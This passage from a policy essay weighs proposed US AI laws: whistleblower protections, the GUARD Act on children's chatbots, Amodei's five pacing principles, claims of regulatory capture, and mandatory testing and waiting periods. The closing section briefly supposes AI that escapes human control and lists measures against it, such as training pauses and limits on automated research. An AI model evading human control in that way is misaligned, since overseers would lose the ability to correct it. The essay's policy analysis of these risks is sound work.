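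Companies also have reasons not to report. In 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with Hawley, Blackburn, Klobuchar and others. Most existing whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but a company can train a dangerous model without breaking any law. The bill would also protect employees who report a serious danger to public safety, public health or national security. An employee fired for reporting could complain to the Labor Department, and go to court if the department was slow.

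Grassley's bill would depend less on the president's goodwill than the TikTok law, which only the attorney general could enforce. A fired engineer could sue under the bill no matter who was president.

Some employees might use the protection soon. According to Axios reporting summarized in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones. Hawks might still worry about leaks to China. The usual solution is to let employees take classified matters to an inspector general or a congressional committee but not to a newspaper.

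Reports would give Congress information it has mostly lacked while writing AI bills, though they wouldn't stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

### Children's chatbots and electricity bills

Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would ban companies from offering minors AI "companions", meaning chatbots that simulate friendship, romance or therapy. Companies would have to check users' ages, and their chatbots would have to state regularly that they are not human. A company could face criminal fines if it knowingly or recklessly offered minors a chatbot that solicited sexual conduct or encouraged suicide.

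Few subjects unite Congress as easily as children's online safety, but the two chambers want different laws. In August a Senate committee advanced four bills on the subject, including measures on chatbots, and several senators called the package that the House had already passed "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reports that the vote on that bill, one of the four, was unanimous. Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, have a separate chatbot bill that emphasizes safety, privacy and tools for parents (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). Having so many overlapping bills can delay a law, because each sponsor hopes their own will pass.

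Two popular laws to protect children, which Congress enacted in the same 1998 spending bill, suggest what could happen afterward. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act required websites to get a parent's consent before they collected data from children under 13, and the Federal Trade Commission still enforces it. The Child Online Protection Act regulated speech instead of data, threatening commercial websites with criminal penalties if they let minors see harmful material. Courts blocked it on free speech grounds before it took effect, and the government lost its last appeal in 2009.

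The GUARD Act's rule that a chatbot must identify itself as a machine would probably survive a court challenge. Its ban on whole categories of conversation would be harder to defend, since in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Supporters can cite a 2025 decision that upheld age checks for pornographic websites, but most chatbot conversations are not pornographic, and adults would have to prove their age too.

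The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research organization that often agrees with the technology industry, opposes age checks and blanket bans. In the foundation's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues for parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in the states. Having so many bills gives supporters some protection, because other states' versions may survive if a court strikes one down.

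Hawley has also pursued his usual remedy, letting people sue. He and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, got a bill that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms into the package of changes to the Senate's defense bill. They have since introduced another to keep companies from forcing such cases into private arbitration, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. A law professor at the hearing she describes warned that a right to sue means little if it ends in secret arbitration. The same is true of whistleblowers' rights, and Grassley's bill would forbid companies to make employees sign them away.

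Like California's reactor moratorium, state rules on what data centers pay for electricity are easier to defend in court, and every household that pays an electric bill has a reason to want them kept. The rules also help hawks, because voters who aren't paying for data centers through their bills are less likely to demand a moratorium on building them. Neither these rules nor the GUARD Act would give the government any information about a model that could design a virus.

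### Amodei's five principles

The most ambitious proposal from the industry came on November 30, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law. He still opposes a general pause but thinks that development has to slow enough for companies to steer it safely. Stanton's report sets out the five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
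- Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine each model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement. One version is a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build the next, which VandeHei and Allen give as 60 to 90 days.
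- The government would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei would combine all this with strict export controls, a block on China's remote access to data centers, and better security for model weights. This is close to McGuire's bargain, in which hawks get to deny China access to AI technology and safety advocates get rules. Amodei also wants decisions to block a model to follow a clear administrative process. Anthropic also wanted this after the Fable 5 shutdown.

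Other companies made similar appeals the same day. VandeHei and Allen reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and wanted companies to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. But industry endorsement does not always help a proposal. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. A month earlier, Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that AI leaders were becoming a political liability.

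### Is it regulatory capture?

Sacks called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to restrain. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971, when he argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. The charge also has some appeal on the left. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) rejects Trump's view that no regulation is necessary, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

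VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks's argument about fixed costs "that big labs can absorb". If complying with the law cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $20 billion, but 20% for a startup that brings in $100 million.

This objection is good against a broad law but weak against a narrow one. The Obernolte–Trahan draft applied its main safety rules only above $500 million in revenue, so the startup would have paid nothing. Sacks has hinted that he might accept such a limit. In October, he wrote that some ideas in a bill drafted by Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected that the bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that most of Silicon Valley would eventually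 cross.

He was right about the direction. If training at that scale cost $30 million today and the price halved every year, it would cost less than $4 million in three years. A law could raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper, or combine it with a revenue limit. But how dangerous a model is doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. A law narrow enough to satisfy Sacks would miss some of those models.

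The capture theory also explains some of the principles better than others. Mandatory audits might well help a large company against a small one, but a waiting period would hurt whoever is ahead, because a company in second place could use the time to catch up. Amodei proposed the waiting period when Anthropic had one of the two strongest public models.

### Testing and the wait

Mandatory testing could satisfy both camps, but it would need stronger supporters than it has now. The government's testing center is small, and its only natural allies are the outside evaluators who would get work from a testing requirement. If Congress licensed private testers, as Amodei suggests, they would become an industry with a reason to lobby for the rule. They might also go easy on the companies that paid them, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. If the government chose the testers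 and funded them through a levy on developers, the industry would remain but have less of a conflict of interest.

The wait is much harder to write into law. It would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones, so a company could avoid it by advancing in small steps. Someone would also have to decide whether an engineer who asks the new model to fix ordinary software is using it to build the next one. Evaluators embedded in the company could judge that best, so the wait depends on having them there. Anthropic already waits voluntarily, but only for 14 days.

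Hawks will ask how a wait would affect the American lead. Suppose a company finishes a much stronger model every six months, and each one makes research 20 percent faster than the last did. If researchers must wait 90 days before they can use each model, they get the improvement for only half of the six months, so progress is about 8 percent slower. An eight-month lead over China would shrink by about a month a year. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would make progress 25 percent slower and shrink the lead by three months a year. The wait therefore shrinks the lead most when AI is accelerating its own development, which is also when safety advocates most want the wait.

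Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American AI companies may shrink their lead over China less than it appears if Chinese companies advance partly by copying or stealing from them. Hawks could reasonably reply that this holds only while China is behind.

Even supporters of pacing don't agree on what they are supporting. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, "No one knows what that means." He thinks the confusion lets opponents attack proposals nobody made and lets supporters promise benefits that no particular rule would deliver. The gene-splicing pause of 1974 was easier because the scientists had named the experiments they would postpone.

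### What can pass and what would reduce risk most

A superintelligence ban fails almost every test, but some people who study the danger think nothing much weaker would work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers Amodei's plan a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. Lifland expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the United States would have to reach an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then negotiate.

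If he is right, a 90-day wait achieves very little. Amodei believes that careful companies under good regulation can make the risks "very small", but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The disagreement is about how hard the technical problem is, which Congress cannot settle by vote.

The most useful measure depends on which danger someone fears. Gene-synthesis screening is practical and effective against a terrorist with a biology model, because the attacker still has to obtain the DNA. Security for model weights is the obvious choice against theft by a foreign government. The power to stop training, limits on automated research and an agreement with China would help most against AI that escapes human control, but they are also the least likely to pass.

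Someone deciding which safety measure to work on has to consider how much their effort would raise its chance of passing, how likely it is to last, and how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a year of campaigning would raise the chance of a federal incident reporting law by 20 percentage points. If the law has an 80 percent chance of lasting and would reduce the risk by 2 percent, the campaign would reduce the risk by 0.32 percent on average. Suppose the same effort would instead raise the chance of an international slowdown by one point. If the slowdown has a 50 percent chance of lasting but would reduce the risk by 40 percent, the average reduction would be 0.2 percent. If the effort raised the chance of a slowdown by two points, the average reduction would be 0.4 percent, and the slowdown would be the better choice. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small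 change in a very uncertain estimate can reverse the answer.

The calculation also assumes the measures are independent, but some make others easier. Chip tracking would help inspectors check a slowdown. Incident reports would show whether a wait is long enough, and a testing center would train the people who might one day have to block a model. Chatbot rules and electricity rates don't make other measures easier. A legislator who wants strong controls later has a reason to prefer modest laws that add to the government's knowledge, even where other modest laws are more popular.

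That approach has its own risk, since the test ban movement faded after its partial victory in 1963. It also assumes there is time. Leicht expects Washington to try to slow AI soon, whether or not anyone has prepared a good way to do it, and he warns that without one, policymakers will choose a flawed version. Freitas-Groff's results suggest that the flawed version might then stay in place for decades.
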